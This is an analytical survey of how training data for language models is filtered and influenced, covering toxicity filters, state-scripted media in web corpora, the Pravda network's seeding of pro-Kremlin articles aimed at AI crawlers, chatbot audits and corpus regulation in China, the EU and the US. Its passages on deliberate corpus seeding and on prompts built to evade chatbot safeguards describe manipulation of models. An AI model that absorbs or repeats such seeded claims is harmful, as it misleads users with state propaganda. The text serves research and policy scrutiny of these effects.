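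Word lists and toxicity filters remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but the size of the gap depends on the tool. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample, the Shutterstock list removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Dolma's classifier removed 0.9 and 0.3 percent, and Perspective removed nearly equal shares, 0.13 and 0.11 percent. Pornographic actors were the largest occupational group among the Western women removed, so part of the gap comes from filters working as intended.

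Stranisci and colleagues reported much larger gaps in 2026, but they compared only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. Among these, the Shutterstock list flagged 77 percent of the sentences about transgender people and 49 percent of those about cisgender people. These percentages don't show how often an ordinary sentence about a transgender person gets flagged.

### The end of Perspective

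Google is closing Perspective API. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what researchers should learn from losing it. Once it closes, nobody will be able to repeat the main experiments on toxicity filtering exactly, because most of them used Perspective to choose the training text, score the results, or both.

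No single tool has replaced Google's Perspective API. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread for users of the Discourse forum software, one participant says customers now use a general language model, which they can adapt to each community. Another option is a guardrail model, which AI companies use to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

It may be reasonable for a guardrail to flag political opinions when a company is deciding what its chatbot should say, but a developer who used the same tool to clean a corpus could remove those opinions without meaning to. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails on sentences that four older filters had passed. Of the sentences that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe or controversial, 23 percent were in its "politically sensitive" category. All three guardrails flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in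 voters.

### Training with and without the filter

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 from which they had removed the documents that Perspective scored as most toxic. They left out the word blocklist. They then trained each model further on question answering and compared it with a model that had seen the full corpus:

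| Documents removed | Text remaining | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |

Filtering out toxic documents made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. The model trained without the *least* toxic documents was the best at recognising toxicity.

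Longpre and colleagues note that the models trained on filtered data may have done worse on questions because they had less text. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since a quality filter that removed 54 percent of C4 still raised the average score by 0.7 percent. The toxicity filter also seems to discard useful writing. In the Pile, another corpus they examined, books had the highest toxicity scores of any source and ranked among the highest for quality.

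Welbl and colleagues measured whose text models lose when their training data is filtered. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds are very strict, and the strictest kept only 22 percent of the documents. Given 25 attempts at each non-toxic prompt, the model trained on unfiltered data produced toxic text at least once for 44 percent of prompts, compared with 17 percent for the most heavily filtered model.

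All the filtered models became worse at predicting ordinary text, but the decline was uneven. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. Afterwards, it did worse on those about female actors. Among ethnic groups, the decline was greatest for text about Hispanic Americans. It was also greater for tweets in African American English than for white-aligned tweets. This is unusually direct evidence for all three links in the chain, because the same filter selected text unevenly, changed the corpus and then changed the model. It doesn't show how large the effect would be at the milder thresholds that developers are more likely to use.

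Developers could instead leave the corpus unfiltered and correct the finished model, but this can cause the same damage. Xu and colleagues tried four corrections on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. All the methods relied on labelled comments, so they inherited the annotators' mistakes.

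### Can toxic text make a model easier to correct?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should keep some toxic text because it makes later correction work better. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Their explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text doesn't represent toxicity separately from other concepts, so suppressing it disrupts unrelated abilities.

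They tested several corrections. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about 13 demographic groups:

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
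| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but with any of the corrections, the model trained on it was less toxic than the C4-only model. Even weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the C4-only model, and did much less harm to general text prediction. Beyond 10 percent, adding more 4chan text made the steered model more toxic again.

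Li and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic text. Their models were small, and C4 had already been filtered with the obscene-word list, so they compared an unusually clean corpus with one that contained a large amount of 4chan text. They also used Perspective to score toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found that, among the outputs from their most filtered model that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". A model could therefore improve its score partly by not mentioning some groups, and Li and colleagues didn't report whether theirs did.

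Still, like Longpre and colleagues, they found that models need examples of abuse to recognise it. The case for filtering to improve general performance has also weakened. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), with enough computing power no existing filter is likely to beat training on unfiltered Common Crawl.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some developers want to filter out dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and they can measure the side effects of doing so. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Applied to dangerous chemistry, the second method could remove a few technical phrases from a news report about a chemical leak at a port and keep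 the rest.

Removing a subject from a model's training data might prevent the model from learning to refuse questions about it. Models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions, and to apply this training to new cases, at least as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering applied it poorly to new cases. Token filtering therefore had fewer side effects here, but it needs a classifier that can label individual tokens.

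Refusing medical content and recognizing abuse are different tasks, which is why this seems to contradict the finding that toxic text helps. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Abuse mostly consists of ordinary words, so a model has to learn which uses of them are abusive.

### Abuse and the people who write about it

Companies have a strong reason to filter too much. A chatbot that produces a slur attracts complaints and news stories, which Herman and Chomsky call "flak", but few people notice when filtering removes text about gay marriage from its training data.

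Both keeping and removing abusive text can harm the people who face the most abuse. They have good reason to want less of it in models, but they also write about it and often have to quote it. If a dockworker posts the threats that a foreman sent her, a word-list filter that removes the threats will also remove her post. A model trained on few such posts may be worse at detecting harassment, which is one of the tasks moderators want models for.

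Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to weigh these harms for 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged, for reasons such as practical information (76 sentences), political viewpoints (54) and first-person testimony (16). They also wanted to remove some sentences that every filter had passed, including advertisements that sexualised women. Two students are a tiny panel. The researchers also deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the true share of mistaken removals is probably lower.

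On the present evidence, word blocklists are the hardest of these tools to defend because they ignore context and are easy to evade. A toxicity classifier with a very high threshold looks much safer. When Longpre and colleagues removed the most toxic 2 percent of C4, question-answering performance did not measurably decline, although they didn't check which groups' writing they had removed.

Developers can also filter out much of the remaining abuse when the model answers. Welbl and colleagues had their unfiltered model write up to four versions of each answer and used a separate classifier to pick the least toxic. This cut its rate of toxic output on harmless prompts from 44 to 5 percent, compared with the 17 percent they achieved by discarding most of the corpus. The classifier can still be biased, but a company can replace it without retraining the model. People who download an open model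 can leave the classifier out, so its developers have more reason to remove some abuse from the corpus.

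## How does state control of the media reach models built elsewhere?

When a government scripts its country's newspapers, it also writes some of the text that foreign AI companies collect. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) uses six linked studies to trace this text from an open corpus to the answers of American chatbots.

Five of the six concern China and look at state-coordinated media, news text that a government scripts or curates. One collection has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. Both party and commercial newspapers printed them on official instructions. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine and carries approved news.

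### State wording in an open corpus

The researchers searched for this wording in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million Chinese documents. They split every text into overlapping sequences of five words. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity of documents $A$ and $B$ is

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of sequences in each document and $n_{AB}$ is the number that appear in both. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two 500-word articles reach it if they share a passage of a little over 100 words. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them involved copying.

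By this measure, 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched. The rate was between 3 and 24 percent for documents that named particular political leaders or institutions, but close to the overall rate for those about football or the weather. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would leave most of the state's wording in the corpus.

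Waight and colleagues point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison inflates the ratio, because it counts every page that shares a passage with state media but only the pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they used the same method to search for text copied from Wikipedia, state-coordinated media still matched 12 times as many documents.

A matching page also doesn't necessarily agree with the government. Most share only some sections with a state article, and a dissident's blog that quoted an official statement at length would count too. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes. Articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the state television news matched even more of the corpus.

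OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what their models had memorised. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were most distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether its continuation nearly matched the real ending. The GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases. The state phrases were less predictable, so the completions probably weren't just guesses. The rates are good evidence that the training data included state text, but poor evidence of how much, because the researchers had picked the phrases that a model was most likely to have memorised.

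### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese, to make three versions. They trained one on scripted news, another on state-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics from the same years, and the third on ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX, excluding state-coordinated text. They then gave all three versions and the base model the same post-training in English, and used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the base model's.

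After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the base model's almost 80 percent of the time. After 64,000, it answered "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China a democratic country. The version trained on unscripted news also said no but described a hybrid system, while the one trained on ordinary pages said yes.

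All three kinds of text, including the ordinary web pages, made answers more favourable on average. Some of the shift therefore comes from Chinese web text in general, and the effect of scripting is only the shift beyond that. The comparison is convincing because the matched news articles hold the topic and period roughly constant.

The size of the effect in a commercial model is much less certain. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that a few thousand articles could dominate what it learned of the language, whereas a commercial model has much more Chinese text to offset them. The scripted news also came last in pretraining, and models tend to be influenced most by the text they were trained on most recently. The researchers repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but that doesn't remove the problem of training order. The "almost 80 percent" measures how often answers were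 more favourable, not how much more favourable they were.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, Korean, which share some written characters and therefore some tokens with Chinese. English answers changed too, but less. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

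### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in English and Chinese, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

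When language models judged the answers, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap. Answers in Chinese were often more favourable to Russia and North Korea too, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

The gap also appeared with questions from real people. In a sample of Chinese speakers' political requests to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. A slant in those answers could end up in text that other people read.

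These audits can't separate the effect of state media from other differences between Chinese and English. Many Chinese writers may sincerely approve of their government, and developers may have post-trained their models differently in each language. Part of the gap could also come from English text being unusually critical of China, if the American press leans toward Washington's view of foreign countries, as Herman and Chomsky argued.

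### Thirty-seven countries

If state control is responsible, the same pattern should appear in other countries that restrict the press. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Hungary and Norway, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of the national language. The threshold matters because no single government controls most of the text in a language like Spanish, which is spoken in many countries. They asked GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English, then compared the results with the country's press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders.

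The less free a country's press, the more strongly answers in its national language favoured the government compared with answers in English. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern mostly held when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in each national language, so the models don't simply answer more positively about every government in these languages.

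This is still a correlation across 37 countries, and those with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Many are poorer, and their citizens may avoid criticising the government online even where nobody scripts the news. Self-censorship is also a result of state control, but adding independent news to the corpus would not remove it. The Chinese experiment makes the causal explanation more plausible, but it does not show how much of the pattern that explanation accounts for in a country such as Tajikistan.

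### Do newer models show the same gap?

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers repeated them on models available in 2026 for a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* page reports that all nine models it covers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The co-author Solomon Messing gives a correlation across countries of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

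The replication excluded any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original audit sent refusals to the judges. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions about the 37 countries, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. Results for models that often refuse are therefore based on a different and perhaps milder set of questions.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows a weakness in measuring slant by the gap between languages. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59 percent of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. When the researchers compared the nine models within each language, it was the most pro-China in both. A company could therefore close the gap by making its model equally slanted in every language.

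Messing also writes that newer models have memorised far more state text. An increase is plausible, since larger models memorise more, but the old and new rates aren't strictly comparable. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the new models were told to continue the text directly and could write up to 256 tokens, four times the earlier limit. The scoring accepts a match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to contain one. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within the same model avoids this problem, and models still completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

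### How official text comes to dominate a language

Suppose dockworkers strike in a country whose government scripts its news. The official news agency blames foreign agitators, and forty newspapers have to print its account. The state covers their costs, so they don't need paywalls. Business sites and bloggers copy the story. Meanwhile, censors delete the dockworkers' posts, and the foreign newspaper that interviewed them blocks AI crawlers, as many reputable outlets do. If few people elsewhere speak the language, nearly all the text about the strike that a model's developer can collect in that language repeats the agency's account, even though the developer never made a decision about the strike.

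Some independent evidence supports several of these steps. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for pages from state media. They used a database that separates government-controlled outlets from editorially independent ones such as the BBC. Among English-language state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

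Most of this change comes from independent broadcasters disappearing from the corpus, not from growth in controlled outlets. State media, controlled and independent together, fell from 0.36 percent of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19 percent in 2025. Multiplying the shares gives controlled outlets about 0.14 percent of the corpus in 2013 and 0.18 percent in 2025, while independent outlets fell from 0.22 to 0.01 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers opting out, because pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed much less.

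The label "controlled" also covers outlets that aren't hostile to the West. The United States has the most English pages from controlled outlets, about 9 million to Russia's 8.3 million, because the database reclassified Voice of America and its sister stations as controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 percent.

In smaller languages, state media can be a substantial part of the corpus. The right-hand column below multiplies the other two:

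| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |

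Training data in Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori depends on state media about as much as training data in Khmer does, but the Nynorsk and Māori broadcasters are editorially independent. Public broadcasters in small languages therefore have a lot of influence over models, whether or not a government controls them.

By Li and colleagues' count, state media make up only 0.2 percent of Chinese-language pages. They identify pages by the outlet's web address, so they miss copies on other sites. The 1.64 percent match rate in CulturaX, a different corpus, suggests that counting addresses can greatly understate how far official wording spreads. Princeton SPIA quotes one of the researchers on this "recirculation" through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages.

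Censorship is harder to measure because it leaves no text to count. One of the Russian laws that prompted the topic filter in *TildeOpen LLM* is the ban on "LGBT propaganda". The government expanded the ban in 2023, and it effectively criminalizes any public departure from the official position.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. Health ministries can also meet these conditions. In a smaller study of 41 vaccination schedules across more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health authorities influence models' answers.

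### A comparison with official sources in the news

State-coordinated media lower AI developers' cost of acquiring text, much as official sources lower newsrooms' cost of gathering news in Herman and Chomsky's account. But developers need far more text than newsrooms and check far less of it. A model trained on a ministry's claim can repeat it years later without indicating its source, whereas a newspaper usually attributes the claim to the ministry.

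The parallel is weaker when it comes to whose claims get through. Under the propaganda model, we would expect American newspapers to be warier of a communist government's statements than of their own government's, but a crawler collects Xinhua's articles as readily as the Pentagon's. The dominant ideology of the developer's country therefore seems to do little to keep out foreign governments' claims at this stage.

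Officials give the Chinese press direct orders, so the propaganda model does not describe it. The process begins to resemble the propaganda model when foreign companies collect the press's text for commercial reasons.

### The Pravda network

Some organisations try to influence models deliberately. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that has republished claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers since April 2022. The French government agency Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, the network published at least 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) puts the figure for 2025 at 6.3 million.

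Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of its English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state outlet RT. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

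In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 34 percent of 450 answers, debunked them in 48 percent, and gave no clear answer in the rest.

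The title overstates what the test can show. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network's articles, so at least 95 false answers had no such link, although two of the chatbots never cite sources. The network doesn't write its own stories, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from RT or a social media post. The links that did appear came from live search, not from training.

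### Seeding or missing information?

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in a Harvard journal, blames chatbots' citations of the Pravda network on data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Its researchers, working from Britain and Switzerland, put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times each in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 34, or 8 percent, cited the Pravda network. All 34 came from narrow questions, including some of NewsGuard's, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

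The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for using prompts designed to evade chatbots' safeguards. Both objections are fair, but the researchers' own 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, so different prompts could easily have changed the result.

Seeding can also create data voids, so it is misleading to treat the two as competing explanations. Someone who invents an event creates a subject that reliable outlets have no reason to cover, then supplies the only articles about it. If seeding worked this way, the network would appear mainly in answers to obscure questions. The reply does show that seeding has much less effect where good reporting exists, and it acknowledges that people can create voids deliberately.

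Later tests have mostly confirmed that the choice of questions matters. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes questions written specifically about data voids. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study in which the British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation.

| Test | Questions about | Answers | Repeated or supported the claim |
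|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | The Pravda network's false claims, including malicious requests | 450 | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | A mixture of obscure and widely debunked claims | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | The Foundation to Battle Injustice's claims | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% |

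These rates also differ because the researchers scored answers differently. GDI counted an answer that repeated a claim even if the chatbot added a warning. Among the answers that repeated a claim, 28 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's and 48 percent of Mistral Large's presented it as true. Those are about 20 percent and 34 percent of all their answers. When asked eight times whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes found no evidence and sometimes stated the capture as fact.

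This inconsistency makes small audits unreliable. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl and colleagues found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in response to 3 of 20 ordinary prompts, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. They call this a sharp increase from earlier audits, in which Claude cited such media 4 percent of the time, but two fewer errors would have eliminated the increase.

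The switch to live search is a more convincing explanation for changes over time. Mezha reports that chatbots' average rate of false claims on NewsGuard's general test rose from 18 to 35 percent in a year. A NewsGuard editor attributed the rise to chatbots searching the web to answer questions they had previously declined. Search also favours free state outlets because chatbots tend to send users to pages they can open, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) points out.

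Ordinary state media can pull a model's answers toward a government's position even without seeding. Li and colleagues had four older models answer questions about 251 disputed territories after retrieving articles from the claimants' state media. Answers differed most between languages when the models retrieved only English-language articles from the country associated with the question's language. Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent, but less likely to agree with Wikipedia.

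Blocking known sites only partly solves the problem. When GDI blocked a list of 191 sites for Claude, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim didn't fall noticeably, though 34 answers are too few to be sure. Other sites may have carried the same claims, just as most of the state wording in CulturaX came from sites outside the government and news media.

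### Has deliberate seeding reached training data?

The Pravda network has reached Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 pages from the network's English site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by publishing a full list of its pages. Links may also have helped, since Common Crawl favours domains that are close to well-connected ones. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) had found that Wikipedia cited the network's articles.

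DFRLab says this material will "almost certainly" skew future models, which seems too confident. Even if all 40,000 pages had been in a single monthly crawl, they would have made up less than 0.002 percent of it, and dataset builders would probably have removed many as duplicates or spam. The risk is greater for claims that nobody else writes about, and in languages with less text.

DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, could continue articles from their opening sentence. Its training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could not settle whether models had learned from them. It gave mixed results for other campaigns:

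- The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- It could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It could not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites. Their pages load text with code that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive contains empty shells.

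DFRLab takes the second result as a sign that Meta's filters removed the text. That is possible, but models memorise only a small part of their training data, so the model may have learned from those articles without being able to reproduce them. Reproducing the RT article also doesn't mean the model treats its claims as true.

The motive, at least, is well documented. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under sanctions. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through imitation encyclopedias, news sites and think tanks, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three encyclopedia sites for Armenia went online before their hosting company blocked them.

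The evidence that state text changes models through training is therefore stronger for China's domestic press, which was not written for AI, than for the Pravda network, which apparently was. Researchers could test the network's effect by repeating the Llama experiment with its articles, mixed into other news in the proportion that survives a developer's filters. They would need to ask the model about both widely reported events and events that only the network describes, because a few thousand pages could determine its answers about the latter without changing its answers about the former.

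## Do political pressure and regulation change what goes into a corpus?

A government can influence a corpus without writing any of it, by making some text risky for developers to keep. Herman and Chomsky's idea of flak, applied to AI, gives the hypothesis that developers leave out some text, or give it less weight, to avoid investigations, bad publicity or lost contracts.

Dropping a single website costs a developer so little that even a very small risk of losing a contract can justify it. Suppose a developer's corpus of 15 trillion tokens is worth $1 billion, and a political website supplies 15 million of those tokens. At the average price per token, the site is worth $1,000. If keeping it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a $20 million contract, the expected loss is $2,000, so the developer is better off dropping the site.

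But dropping the site doesn't change a chatbot that people are already using. When officials complain about an answer, the company can rewrite the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) within hours. More post-training takes longer, and a new pretraining run can take months. I therefore expect companies to respond to complaints about answers by changing system prompts and post-training first, even where the corpus caused the problem.

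### What would count as evidence?

The most direct evidence would be a website disappearing from a developer's source list after a complaint, with no better explanation, such as cost or quality. Leading developers don't publish these lists, but outsiders could compare successive base models, which have had no post-training and can run without a system prompt. If a company's finished assistant shifts on a subject but its base model doesn't, the corpus is probably not responsible.

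If developers adjust a corpus before anyone complains, the change is harder to detect because there is no complaint to date it from. Researchers would need to compare developers that sell to the US government with those that don't, and subjects that officials attack with similar subjects that they ignore. Nobody seems to have done this. The available evidence is rules and letters that show how pressure could affect a corpus, and some statements from developers about what they changed.

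### China's limit on unlawful content

China directly regulates what goes into a corpus. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer services to the public to use training data from lawful sources. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for this in a document called TC260-003. Before collecting text from a source, a developer has to check a sample of it, and should not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. After collection, staff inspect at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, and at least 96 percent of them must pass.

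GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but companies need to register public chatbots with the authorities, which gives them a strong reason to follow it. The forbidden category includes pornography, incitement to violence, and political offences such as undermining national unity.

A limit on how much forbidden text a source can contain also removes permitted text. For example, two dockworkers' forums might each have 10,000 posts, including some that accuse officials of breaking a strike unlawfully, all of which a censor would object to. If one forum has 400 such posts, or 4 percent, it is within the limit, and the developer can delete them and keep the other 9,600. If the other has 600, or 6 percent, it exceeds the limit, and the developer loses all 10,000 posts, including the ones about wages and crane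 maintenance.

Sampling makes the rule stricter for sites near the limit. A developer who checks 400 random posts from the first forum will, by chance, find more than 5 percent forbidden about one time in eight. A cautious company might skip any forum where people argue about politics to avoid the inspection. That would be the kind of advance adjustment the flak hypothesis predicts, though here the pressure comes from regulation.

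Chinese developers rarely publish their corpora, so outsiders don't know how much text they have dropped under this rule. Outsiders can't infer it from the models' answers either, because the same standard requires chatbots to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden test questions, and a company can meet that requirement through post-training alone.

### Europe's list of websites

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who brings a general-purpose model to the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

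In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks developers to name the large public datasets and the crawlers they used, state whether they bought licensed data, and list the top 10 percent of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content came from each. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a crawl as large as Common Crawl's in November 2026, 10 percent would be about 3.4 million domains, so a regional newspaper would have a reasonable chance of appearing.

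The duty doesn't forbid any source, and a developer can comply without changing its corpus. The summary also leaves out mixture weights. A reader could learn that a developer trained a model on both the newspaper and a state news agency, but not that it sampled the agency's text ten times as often.

Still, a public list makes flak easier. In 2023, The Washington Post ranked the websites in C4 by size and drew attention to the Russian state outlet RT at number 65 and the white nationalist site VDare at number 993. A developer that expects reporters to search its summary the same way may remove the most embarrassing sites from its corpus first. It is unclear whether any developer has done this. A single summary can't show it, because it lists only what stayed in, but successive summaries from one company might show which large sites had disappeared.

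### A condition on federal contracts

In the United States, the government influences language models mainly through purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

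The order and its examples concern model outputs. In one example, an image generator changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. A corpus taken from the web is unlikely to have caused that, because very few web pages show a female pope. Companies can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results. If an agency ends a contract because a company broke the rules and didn't fix the problem, the company pays for removing the model.

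The guidance that followed in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), comes a little closer to the corpus. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- "model, system, and/or data cards", which are short technical summaries
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

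A data card would describe the corpus, but the guidance's "and/or" wording means a vendor can supply one of the other documents instead. Agencies may also ask about bias tests, pretraining decisions that affect factual accuracy, and changes made to comply with another government's rules. A developer that had deleted websites to respect European opt-outs might have to disclose that. The guidance does not require developers to add or remove sources, and it expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

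Only one of these American documents expressly treated the choice of training text as a possible violation, and that wording didn't last. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, published a draft contract clause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the draft, which said contractors "must not intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs and listed "training data selection" first among the methods of doing so.

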